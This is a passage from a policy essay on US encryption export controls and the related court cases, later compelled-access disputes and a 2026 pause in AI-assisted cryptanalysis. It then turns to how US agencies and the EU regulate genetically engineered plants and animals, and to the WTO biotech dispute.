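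The 1996 rule kept the distinction between print and disk. The Commerce Department reserved the option of controlling printed code that a machine could scan, but never used it. In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the source code for a new version of PGP in 12 volumes totalling more than 6,000 pages. The company exported the books legally, and volunteers in Europe, organised from Norway, scanned them and corrected the scanning errors. Anyone in the world could then download the finished program.

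This is a clear case of avoision. The company did nothing the rule's text prohibited, but foreigners still obtained the software the rule was meant to keep from them. Scanning and proofreading the books took about a thousand hours, by the volunteers' account. Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's company, used the same route commercially in 1998. Its Dutch subsidiary sold a program that Swiss engineers had built from the printed books.

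Other companies had their encryption written abroad from the start. The Commerce Department anticipated this in 1996 by prohibiting Americans from giving foreigners technical help with controlled encryption, so firms had to keep their American engineers away from the work. In 1997 the computer maker Sun Microsystems announced that it would sell encryption software from Elvis+, a Russian company in which it held a minority stake, and US officials examined whether Sun had helped to write it. RSA Data Security took a safer approach in 1999 by opening an Australian subsidiary and hiring two programmers who had already written a popular encryption library there.

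The arrangements were ordinary jurisdictional arbitrage, but they moved skilled work out of the United States. The control was meant to preserve an American advantage, but it gave American companies a reason to train and pay foreign cryptographers.

### What the courts decided

Three people sued over the right to publish code. Philip Karn, an engineer, had asked the State Department to rule on *Applied Cryptography* and its disk, and had received conflicting decisions. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs on a course website.

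| Case | Main ruling | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| *Karn v. Department of State* | A district court rejected the challenge in March 1996 | The appeals court sent it back in January 1997 because of the transfer; the 2000 rules overtook it before any appeals court ruled on the merits |
| *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* | A Ninth Circuit panel held in May 1999 that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment | The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 to rehear the case; a district court dismissed it in 2003 |
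| *Junger v. Daley* | The Sixth Circuit held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code | The holding is still good law in that circuit, but the court did not decide whether the export rules were valid |

The transfer disrupted Karn's and Bernstein's cases. Karn had lost partly because the munitions statute barred courts from reviewing the State Department's decision to put an item on its list. By the time of his appeal, the Commerce Department had taken over under a different law, so the judges sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider what it could review. Bernstein won a ruling against the State Department's rules in December 1996, weeks before the Commerce Department replaced them. He had to challenge the new rules separately, and won again in August 1997. Clinton had ordered the transfer before the December ruling, so he was not reacting to it, although a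 judge had already held in April that source code was speech.

The Commerce Department seems to have written its rule with this litigation in mind. It said it controlled encryption software because of the software's "functional capacity" to encrypt, not because of any information the code conveyed. The Ninth Circuit panel was unconvinced, finding that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion over publication, without proper time limits or court review. Lawyers call a licensing requirement for speech a prior restraint, which the First Amendment rarely allows.

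Junger is the only surviving appeals court ruling from these cases that code is speech, though Bernstein is often credited with establishing this. The Sixth Circuit also said in Junger that rules on what code does need only pass intermediate scrutiny, the test the Supreme Court later applied in the TikTok case. Neither Bernstein nor Junger settles whether AI model weights are speech.

### How long a key-length limit lasts

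A limit on key length is a threshold rule that caps the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles that number. A 56-bit key therefore has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many possible values as a 40-bit key.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that also supported Bernstein's case, won a public code-breaking contest by finding a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours. Its machine cost less than $250,000 and tested about 90 billion keys a second. The table applies that rate to other key lengths. On average, an attacker would find the key in half the time shown, and the rate would be somewhat different for other ciphers.

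| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try all of them | Place in policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds | Quick export approval from 1992 |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.3 days | Allowed in return for key-recovery plans from December 1996 |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.5 years | Limit for mass-market products agreed by 33 countries in December 1998 |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 426,000 years | Clipper chip |
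| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years | Exportable to most customers from January 2000 |

The personal computer that needed a month to break a 40-bit key in 1992 tested roughly 420,000 keys a second. It would have needed more than 5,000 years for a 56-bit key. The 1998 machine was about 210,000 times as fast, which more than offset the 16 extra bits. A well-funded attacker in 1998 could therefore break a 56-bit key in less time than an office computer had needed to break a 40-bit key six years earlier.

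A French student broke a 40-bit key from the Netscape browser in eight days in August 1995, using spare time on about 120 computers. The Commerce Department allowed 56-bit exports at the end of 1996, and volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet broke a 56-bit key in June 1997. Each successful attack made it harder for officials to tell foreign banks that the permitted products were safe.

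Weak "export-grade" encryption outlasted the export rules that led to it. Web servers and browsers had to support it in the 1990s so that American and foreign software could communicate, and many programmers left the old options in place after 2000. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which someone who controlled part of the network could trick modern software into using 512-bit export-grade public keys. Attackers can break such a key by solving a mathematical problem instead of trying every value, and researchers broke one in less than eight hours for about $100 of rented computing time. The NSA's public website was among those vulnerable to FREAK. Software makers then removed the old options, 15 years after the legal reason for them had ended.

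### Why did the government give way in 2000?

The key-recovery plan failed well before the controls ended. In September 1998 the Commerce Department let banks use encryption of any key length within their own organisations, without key recovery. By the end of the year it had extended similar permissions to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to insurers, health-care providers and online merchants in more than 40 countries. It had also stopped requiring key-recovery plans from companies that wanted to export 56-bit encryption.

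The White House announced the main change in September 1999, and the rule took effect on 14 January 2000. After a one-time technical review, companies could export encryption of any key length to non-government customers everywhere except seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments. Programmers could post public source code on the internet if they notified the Commerce Department. Diffie and Landau report that industry regarded the rules as a victory.

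Many programmers credit the courts for the looser controls. *On 40-bit encryption* (Harris, 2014), a mailing-list post, calls Bernstein's lawsuit the main reason. The timing gives this some support, since the White House announced its change only four months after the Ninth Circuit panel ruled. The special treatment of source code also looks like a response to the litigation. But the panel had limited its decision to source code, and companies mostly sold finished programs and hardware. The government had also begun to relax the rules for banks in 1998, before any appeals court had ruled against it. The lawsuits probably explain why programmers could post code freely, but they don't explain why a company could sell a 128-bit product to a foreign manufacturer.

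Foreign supply undermined the policy's purpose. In June 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University identified 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong ciphers. Bruce Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar repeated the survey in 2016 and found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. The two teams searched in different ways and Schneier's team regarded its list as incomplete, so the lower foreign count in 2016 doesn't show that foreign supply shrank.

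Both counts show that products existed, but not how many people used them. Most computer users in the 1990s used whatever encryption came with their American browser or operating system, so the controls could keep much of the world's communication weakly protected even though hundreds of alternatives were on sale. Officials had also known about foreign products for years, and Clinton had formally told them to disregard the issue in 1996. The surveys mattered mainly because they gave American companies evidence that the rules were losing them sales.

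Those companies had a strong case by 1999. Online commerce was growing fast, and customers would not send card numbers over connections that a student could break. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes a sustained campaign by industry groups, privacy advocates and technical experts from across the political spectrum. More than 250 members of the House of Representatives, a majority, sponsored a bill to end most of the controls. If the administration had waited, Congress might have written the new rules itself, perhaps without the technical review. The Commerce Department relaxed the rules first for banks and multinational companies, which also fits a commercial explanation.

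Security agencies may have become more willing to accept the change because they could get information in other ways. The technical review let the government examine products before companies exported them. When the White House announced the change, it also proposed $80 million for an FBI centre to help investigators deal with encryption. Documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the agency was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included influencing the design of commercial products so that it could exploit them. These documents describe what the NSA did later, so they can't prove what persuaded officials in 1999. But strict controls never returned, even after the attacks of 2001, as Diffie and Landau point out in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, and the documents help to explain why.

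Commercial pressure, backed by a likely defeat in Congress, best explains the timing and breadth of the change. The 1996 transfer probably still helped the government keep the controls a little longer, because it interrupted two lawsuits and kept foreign availability out of licensing decisions. But it also put encryption under a department that usually balances security against trade, and whose system of broad exceptions made it easy to relax the rules in stages. BIS still lists strong encryption as a controlled item, and exporters of some products must submit them for review or send in reports, but few ordinary sales need a licence.

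### Governments look for access under other laws

After 2000, governments that wanted to read encrypted data could no longer rely on keeping strong encryption products off the market, so they tried to compel the companies that made these products to help.

The FBI turned to the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their work. It wanted to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. Without that limit, a computer could find a four-digit passcode in minutes, because there are only 10,000 possibilities. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limit.

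Apple objected that an eighteenth-century law did not allow a court to force a company to weaken its own product. The government replied that Apple was closely connected to the phone, that the request was limited to one device and that nobody else could help. Two weeks after the California order, a judge in Brooklyn rejected a similar request. He reasoned that Congress had considered what communications companies must do for investigators, in a 1994 wiretapping statute and later debates, and had not imposed this duty. The California dispute ended in March without a ruling on the law, because the FBI paid an outside firm to open the phone, which showed that the government had been wrong to say only Apple could help. No appeals court has decided whether the eighteenth-century law allows such an order.

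British ministers have a more specific statute, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. It lets them issue a "technical capability notice", which requires a company to maintain the ability to give the authorities data and forbids it from revealing that the notice exists. In January 2025 they gave Apple a notice covering users' encrypted cloud backups worldwide. The news leaked the next month. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers instead of building access into it, and challenged the notice before a tribunal.

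In August 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported that ministers had issued a new notice in September, limited to British users. At the end of 2025 Apple was still withholding the feature in Britain. Britain had claimed power over foreigners' data because Apple did business in Britain, which shows how far a market-access rule can reach. It narrowed the claim after the US government, rather than a court, objected.

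The European Union approached encryption through child protection and the rules of its single market. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation under which authorities could order messaging services to search for images of child sexual abuse and for attempts to groom children. A service that uses end-to-end encryption can't read its users' messages, so it would have had to scan them on the sender's phone before encrypting them. Supporters argued that a company's choice of design should not exempt it from a duty to protect children. Critics replied that searching every user's private messages defeats the purpose of encryption, even if the encryption itself isn't broken.

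In 2023, the European Parliament adopted a position that excluded end-to-end encrypted messages from scanning. National governments were divided for three years, and Germany's opposition helped defeat a plan for compulsory scanning in October 2025. The next month, the governments agreed on a version that left scanning voluntary, which allowed negotiations with Parliament to begin.

### The pause in cryptography research in 2026

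In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic openly published two mathematical attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model, neither of which affected systems in use. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one attack against HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

The next findings did affect encryption in use, and the companies did not publish them. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the findings to the government, were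 withholding their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The statement does not mention a request to stop research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had paused such work at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic's pause had begun in October. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause, but adds that it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

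The NSA is considering further restrictions, according to the Reuters sources. It might require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and might demand to see important findings first. The American Council on Education's committee proposed a similar review of papers more than 40 years earlier, but that review was voluntary, and the NSA may now want to make it compulsory. The government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading in the 1990s, but it now urges everyone to adopt stronger encryption and wants to stop code-breaking methods from spreading.

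Nobody has publicly identified a legal basis for the pause. Anthropic and OpenAI cited no order or statute in their statement, and Reuters could not determine whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them. The companies may have agreed to the pause without being legally required to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work should proceed. VandeHei says the NSA's wider, unpublicised scrutiny of unreleased models resembles "a secret regulatory regime".

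An informal request is useful in an emergency because the government doesn't have to publish a rule that would show adversaries where to look. But it also gives outside researchers no published decision to challenge and no way to know when the restriction should end. One Reuters source said some non-American cryptographers might see their own work classified and lose access to it. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, predicted the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research instead. His prediction repeats the old argument from foreign availability, which is stronger if Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones, as some estimates in the Reuters report suggest.

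If the government wanted a formal basis, export-control law would be an obvious candidate. It already covers sharing controlled know-how with foreign nationals inside the United States, and American AI companies employ many foreign experts. The regulations exempt fundamental research that scientists ordinarily publish, but only if the researchers have not accepted commercial or security restrictions on publication. A company that agrees to keep its results secret may therefore weaken its claim to the exemption.

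## How did laws written for pests, pesticides and drugs come to govern biotechnology?

The encryption controls applied only when someone sent a product or its code abroad. Biotechnology can fall under several kinds of law, because the same laboratory methods can produce a crop, a vaccine, a farm animal or a microbe that cleans up waste. In 1986 the Reagan administration decided to regulate all of these products under laws that Congress had already passed for other purposes. Three agencies do most of the regulating. The Agriculture Department (USDA) regulates engineered plants as possible plant pests, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates those that produce pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees food and treats altered DNA in an animal as a veterinary drug.

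### Why the United States has no biotechnology statute

A White House working group began considering how to regulate biotechnology in spring 1984. According to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), the group chose not to ask Congress for a new law because existing laws could protect the public sooner and give companies more certainty, and because engineered products had so many uses that no single statute seemed to fit them all. The group also wanted to avoid impeding "the growth of an infant industry".

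The Christian Science Monitor's *Biotech companies 'flash a thumbs-up' on US guidelines* reported in 1986 that companies had complained they could not tell which of many statutes applied to them. The framework gave them a chart that assigned each type of product to an agency and named a lead agency where several had jurisdiction.

The argument about speed is more convincing than the argument that one statute could not work, since European governments passed a general law on engineered organisms only four years later. Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, raised a different problem, which was that agencies were using old laws that dealt with finished products to regulate research as well.

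| Agency | Older law | Legal hook | What a developer must usually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDA, through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) | Plant Quarantine Act of 1912 and Federal Plant Pest Act of 1957, which Congress merged into the Plant Protection Act in 2000 | A plant pest contributed DNA or helped to insert it | Get a permit or notify APHIS before moving or planting the organism; petition for release from the rules |
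| EPA | Pesticide law of 1947; Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 | A plant makes a substance that fights pests, or a microbe combines DNA from different genera and so counts as a new chemical | Register the pesticide, or notify the EPA before making the microbe |
| FDA | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 | Someone sells the product as food, or altered DNA changes an animal's body | Consult the FDA voluntarily about plant foods; get approval for most altered animals |

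Agencies had to stretch each law somewhat to cover biotechnology. Early plant engineers usually inserted genes with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants, or switched them on with a fragment of a plant virus. APHIS could therefore regulate nearly every engineered crop as a potential pest, even though the fragments could not infect anything. The EPA regulates the insecticide in insect-resistant maize and the DNA that produces it, but leaves the plant itself to USDA. The FDA relies on a definition of drugs that includes anything, other than food, intended to change the structure or function of an animal's body.

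Lawyers distinguish product-based regulation, which depends on an organism's traits and possible effects, from process-based regulation, which depends on how it was made. The 1986 framework is product-based in principle. The rules that USDA's APHIS issued in 1987 were partly process-based in practice, because they covered only engineered organisms and depended on where the DNA had come from. A breeder who produced the same trait by crossing plants did not need a permit.

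### Two grasses with the same trait

Scotts, an American lawn-care company, developed two grasses that showed how much regulation depended on the source of the DNA. Both survive glyphosate, a common weedkiller, which would let groundskeepers and homeowners spray a whole lawn and kill only the weeds.

Scotts developed the first, a creeping bentgrass for golf courses, with the seed company Monsanto. Its tolerance gene came from a strain of *Agrobacterium*. According to APHIS's risk assessment of the bentgrass, an engineered organism is a "regulated article" under the rules if a plant pest supplied, received or carried the inserted DNA. Scotts therefore needed APHIS's permission for field trials. In 2003 pollen from a trial in Oregon fertilised wild grasses miles away, and resistant plants became established outside the test area. Scotts agreed in 2007 to pay a $500,000 penalty for breaking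 the trial rules.

For its second grass, a Kentucky bluegrass, Scotts took DNA from maize, rice and *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in laboratories. It inserted the DNA with a gene gun, which fires coated metal particles into plant cells. The result contained no microbial material, according to a Greenwire report that appears in GMWatch's *In major shift, USDA clears way for GM bluegrass* (2011). In September 2010 Scotts asked USDA in writing to confirm that its rules did not cover the grass. APHIS agreed in July 2011, although nobody had shown that the bluegrass was safer than the bentgrass. In a letter that Beyond Pesticides quotes, the agency wrote that it had "no reason to believe it is a plant pest".

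The Plant Protection Act also lets USDA restrict noxious weeds, and two campaign groups had asked it to list herbicide-tolerant bluegrass as one. Farm and Dairy's *USDA responds to regulation requests regarding Kentucky bluegrass* reports that APHIS refused to list either Scotts' grass or the ordinary kind. The power to restrict weeds would have fit public concerns better, because people feared that the grass would spread and be hard to kill, not that it would infect crops.

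Scotts soon treated the decision as a general rule. In *Enhanced Turfgrass Quality St. Augustinegrass* (Shank 2012), a letter to APHIS, a Scotts vice president cited the bluegrass ruling and said the company planned to begin field trials of another grass. The company sent a similar letter about tall fescue in 2013. Dozens of other developers wrote to APHIS to confirm that their plants were outside the rules, and the inquiries became a standard procedure called "Am I Regulated?".

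Whether this was avoision depends on which purpose one considers. The 1957 statute was meant to keep out organisms that damage plants, and the bluegrass did not defeat that purpose. But the government had told the public in 1986 that its agencies together would cover the full range of engineered organisms, and the bluegrass escaped the review this implied.

The bentgrass eventually reached the same legal position. Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA will not regulate Scotts' and Monsanto's glyphosate-resistant GMO grass* (2017) quotes APHIS's conclusion after it reviewed the companies' petition. Once APHIS finds that an organism is not a plant pest, it has no authority under the Act to keep regulating the organism as one. The Ninth Circuit confirmed this in 2013 in a case about herbicide-tolerant alfalfa. APHIS therefore had to deregulate the grass even though it had already escaped from a trial,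 because spreading and surviving weedkiller do not make a plant a pest under the Act.

### The mushroom and the 2020 rule

Gene editing further weakened the legal basis for regulating engineered plants as potential plant pests. The best-known method, CRISPR, uses a protein that cuts DNA at a chosen place. When the cell repairs the cut, it often loses a few nucleotides (DNA letters), which can disable a gene without adding anything from another species.

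Yinong Yang, a plant pathologist at Pennsylvania State University, used CRISPR to disable one of the genes that make white button mushrooms turn brown. In April 2016 APHIS told Yang that its rules did not cover the mushroom, because it contained no introduced genetic material and APHIS had no reason to consider it a plant pest. It was the first CRISPR-edited organism to receive such an answer. The letter did not settle any questions the FDA might have about the mushroom as food.

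APHIS replaced its 1987 rules in May 2020 with the SECURE rule, which focused on the plant's properties more than on the source of its DNA. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) describes how the rule worked. It exempted plants that developers could have produced by conventional breeding, and developers could decide for themselves whether their plants qualified or ask APHIS to confirm it. APHIS reviewed other engineered plants for a plausible plant-pest risk, which took about 41 days on average, and only plants that posed such a risk needed continuing permits.

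The rule exempted many gene-edited plants, and the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most engineered plants would now escape review. But the rule also widened oversight, because a plant like the Scotts bluegrass, with genes from unrelated species, could no longer avoid review simply because its makers had used a gene gun.

Farming and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 a federal judge in California struck the rule down. The judge held that APHIS had not properly explained why the rule left out its power over noxious weeds, which earlier proposals had used. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*, he also held that APHIS had failed to analyse conflicting scientific evidence about the conventional-breeding exemption. These were faults in APHIS's reasoning,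 so the case did not depend on how far courts must defer to an agency's reading of its statute.

The decision applied only to the future, so developers kept the exemptions that at least 99 plants had already received. A competitor with a very similar plant now had to follow the old rules, which APHIS brought back in stages. APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations* dates the return of permits and "Am I Regulated?" inquiries to January 2025, of notifications to February, and of petitions to March.

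The plaintiffs won the stricter oversight they wanted for many plants, but their lawsuit also restored the gap that Scotts had used. Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation* notes that coverage under the old rules again depends largely on whether developers used a plant pest. A company can therefore take an engineered plant outside USDA's control by using DNA that doesn't come from a plant pest and inserting it with a gene gun.

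APHIS was still using the restored rules in late 2026. In August it deregulated an American chestnut engineered to tolerate blight (Bergeson, 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*). The tree's developers had petitioned in 2020. In November APHIS announced a petition to deregulate an engineered maize (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*).

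USDA has two ideas for replacing these rules. APHIS planned an interim rule for 2026 that would exempt some low-risk plants and microbes or simplify their review. USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) went further in May. It asked whether the department should stop distinguishing engineered organisms from conventional ones, and suggested regulating them under its general rules for moving plant pests. This would be the most consistent form of product-based regulation, but most engineered crops are not pests, so USDA might have no reason to review them. The department also says in the notice that decades of reviews have revealed no distinct set of plant-pest risks from engineering. That supports dropping the pest reviews but doesn't address critics' concerns about weeds or herbicide use.

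### A salmon, an aquarium fish and a fight over livestock

The legal definition of an animal drug, by contrast, is too broad. It covers articles intended to affect the structure or function of an animal's body, and any change to the animal's DNA is likely to do that. The FDA has therefore had to decide which altered animals not to regulate.

AquaBounty, an American company, gave Atlantic salmon a growth-hormone gene from Chinook salmon and a genetic switch from the ocean pout, an eel-like fish. The fish, sold as AquAdvantage, reached market size in about half the usual time. AquaBounty opened a file with the FDA in 1995, but the FDA did not publish a general policy on engineered animals until 2009. It approved the salmon in November 2015. Congress then required a labelling policy before sales could begin, so the FDA blocked imports until 2019.

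Opponents challenged the approval in court. In 2019 a federal judge in California held that the drug law gave the FDA authority over engineered animals. In 2020 the same judge found that the FDA had not properly assessed what might happen if the salmon escaped and bred in the wild, and ordered more analysis, but left the approval in place. American sales began in 2021, about 26 years after AquaBounty first went to the FDA. The company stopped farming fish at the end of 2024.

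GloFish, by contrast, reached shops within weeks of an FDA statement. These aquarium fish glow because they carry genes from jellyfish or other sea creatures. In December 2003 the FDA said it saw no reason to regulate them, since people don't eat tropical aquarium fish and there was no evidence that GloFish threatened the environment more than ordinary zebrafish. Under the FDA's later reading of the drug law, the added gene in a GloFish is a drug, as is the one in the salmon.

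There were good reasons to treat the fish differently. Salmon are food and can survive in North American waters, while tropical zebrafish mostly can't. But the FDA made the distinction through its discretion over enforcement, and judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. A court in Washington dismissed campaigners' challenge on those grounds in 2006, whereas opponents of the salmon could challenge its approval. Opponents of the GloFish had more success at California's Fish and Game Commission, which kept the fish off sale in the state until 2015.

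In January 2017 the FDA proposed to apply its drug rules to gene-edited animals as well as to those with DNA from other species. Livestock producers wanted USDA to regulate their animals instead, and the National Pork Producers Council, a trade association, campaigned for the change. In December 2020 USDA announced a plan to take over the regulation of gene-edited cattle, pigs, sheep, goats, poultry and some other farmed species, using its powers over animal disease and meat inspection. The FDA would have continued to regulate animals altered for medical purposes.

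Producers argued that drug approval was too slow and expensive for changes that conventional breeding could produce, and that the rules treated a farm like a drug factory. They warned that Brazil, Argentina and other competitors would get ahead. USDA also had more experience with farm animals.

The FDA and consumer groups answered that edited animals could contain mistakes their developers had missed. In 2019, FDA scientists examined the DNA of cattle that Recombinetics, a Minnesota company, had edited so that they would not grow horns. The company believed the edit had caused no unintended changes, but the scientists found that bacterial DNA, including genes for antibiotic resistance, had also entered the genome. Critics added that USDA promotes American farm products, which resembles the conflict of duties that led Congress to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission.

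The evidence from the cattle strongly supports independent review, though not necessarily review under a drug law. USDA could have demanded the same DNA data if its statutes allowed it, but its authority was doubtful because its animal-health law concerns pests and diseases of livestock. An edit unrelated to disease might have fallen outside that law, as the bluegrass fell outside the plant-pest rules.

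On 19 January 2021, the day before President Biden took office, USDA announced an agreement with the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, to carry out the transfer. A senior health official signed it, but the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, refused to and said publicly that the FDA did not support it. The new administration did not turn the plan into a rule, and the FDA kept its authority but used it more flexibly. In 2022 it let a company market products from heat-tolerant cattle without full approval because it judged their gene edit low-risk, and in April 2025 it approved pigs that resist a common viral disease. USDA's 2026 request for information concerns plants, microbes and insects, so it does not reopen the dispute.

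### Europe regulates the method

European governments wrote a law specifically for genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in 1990 and replaced it in 2001. The law covers organisms with genetic material altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Developers must assess the risks and get authorisation before planting or selling them. This process-based regulation avoids the gap Scotts found because the source of the DNA does not determine whether the law applies.

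But the 2001 directive exempts mutagenesis, the general term for causing mutations, because European farmers were already growing varieties produced by mutation breeding. In this method, used since the early twentieth century, breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals, which cause many random mutations, and then select the useful plants. The directive's preamble refers to methods with a long safety record.

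French farming and environmental groups asked whether newer methods had the same exemption. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that methods that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001 remained under the full law. A plant with one edited DNA letter therefore needed authorisation, while a plant with hundreds of random mutations from radiation did not.

The court had a reasonable basis in the text, since lawmakers in 2001 could not have judged the safety of methods that hardly existed. But the result was difficult to enforce, because laboratories cannot tell an edited plant from a conventional one if their DNA is identical, as the Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026) acknowledges. An importer who did not disclose the editing might never be caught.

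The European Commission proposed new rules for edited plants in 2023. Inf'OGM, a French group critical of GMOs, reports that 18 of the 27 EU governments voted for the final text in April 2026. They represented 66.59% of the EU's population, just above the required 65%. Parliament approved the text without amendment on 17 June. According to the European Commission, the regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Edited plants remain under the old GMO rules until then.

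The regulation covers plants that developers make by editing or by inserting DNA from the breeders' gene pool, meaning species that breeders can cross with the plant. It places them in two categories. Category 1 plants will escape the GMO rules once an authority has verified that they meet these limits:

- Each insertion or substitution in an edited plant has at most 20 nucleotides. A deletion can be of any length.
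- An edited plant has no more than three such changes in any one protein-coding sequence.
- DNA from the breeders' gene pool can be longer than 20 nucleotides, but generally must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes.
- The plant has at most 20 changes in total for each set of chromosomes. The maximum is therefore 40 for maize, which has two sets, and 120 for bread wheat, which has six.

Category 2 covers the other plants under the regulation. Their developers will still need authorisation, though the risk assessment will be more flexible, and national governments can ban farmers from growing them.

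Some plants belong in category 2 whatever the size of the edit. Parliament insisted on excluding herbicide-tolerant plants from category 1, and the final text also excludes plants that make known insecticides. Parliament gave way on labels, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Statement of the Council's Reasons* (2026), so bags of category 1 seed will need a label but food from the plants will not. Organic farmers can't use plants from either category.

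Developers will probably design plants to stay below the 20-nucleotide threshold, which is made easier because they can often disable a gene with a small deletion. The exclusion of certain traits may be harder to apply, since it depends on which traits the developer intended. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) notes that, as a safeguard, developers must submit scientific evidence linking each change to its intended trait.

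Europe has moved towards product-based regulation but kept part of the old approach. If a breeder uses chemicals to induce herbicide tolerance in a plant, the plant remains exempt, but a gene-edited plant with the same mutation will be in category 2. The regulation also leaves out fungi, microbes and animals. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists the lack of a route for farm animals and microbes among the reform's remaining limits. The table compares the two systems.

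| Organism | USDA's plant-pest rules, late 2026 | EU rules from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat with random mutations from radiation | Not covered | Exempt |
| Wheat with a small edited deletion | Not covered if it contains no plant-pest DNA | Category 1 |
| Edited herbicide-tolerant wheat | Not covered if it contains no plant-pest DNA | Category 2 |
| Scotts bluegrass, with DNA from unrelated plants | Not covered | Full GMO law |
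| Penn State's edited mushroom | Not covered | Full GMO law |

### The WTO case and the Cartagena Protocol

American farmers adopted engineered maize and soya quickly in the late 1990s, just as European consumers were turning against them. The EU stopped approving new varieties in 1998. In June 1999 several member governments said they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU had no formal ban for exporters to challenge, but applications made no progress.

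The two sides took the conflict to different international venues, the same kind of regime shifting that developing countries used against TRIPS. The United States preferred the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreement on food safety and plant and animal health requires governments to base restrictions on a scientific risk assessment and to complete approval procedures without undue delay. The EU and many developing countries preferred the Convention on Biological Diversity, an environmental treaty that the United States has never ratified. Under that treaty they negotiated the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in January 2000.

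The Protocol requires an exporter to get the importing country's consent before first shipping a living modified organism, such as seed, for release into the environment. The importer can refuse even if the scientific evidence of harm is uncertain. The United States and five other exporting countries, known as the Miami Group, won weaker rules for grain intended for eating or processing rather than planting. Exporters must identify these shipments but do not have to go through the consent procedure for each new variety. Negotiators did not resolve whether the Protocol or other treaties should prevail. The Protocol's preamble states both that it does not change rights under other agreements and that it is not subordinate to them.

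The United States, Canada and Argentina began the WTO case in May 2003. The WTO set up a panel on 29 August, and the Protocol came into force two weeks later. The EU argued that the panel should take the Protocol into account when it interpreted the trade rules. The panel refused, because the United States was not a party to the Protocol and Canada and Argentina had signed but not ratified it. A government therefore could not use the Protocol to weaken its obligations to countries that had not joined it.

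In its 2006 report, the panel found that the EU had maintained a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, and that this had caused undue delay. It also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. It ruled against bans that six EU countries had imposed on varieties the EU had already approved, because the governments had not based the bans on adequate risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether engineered food was safe or equivalent to conventional food, or whether the EU could require approval before sale, so the EU kept its law.

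The ruling changed less than the exporters had hoped. The EU had already resumed approvals in May 2004, more than two years earlier, although the pending case probably added pressure. The EU did not appeal, and it settled with Canada in 2009 and Argentina in 2010. The United States never imposed the trade penalties it had threatened. The EU slowly approved dozens of engineered crops for import, mostly as animal feed.

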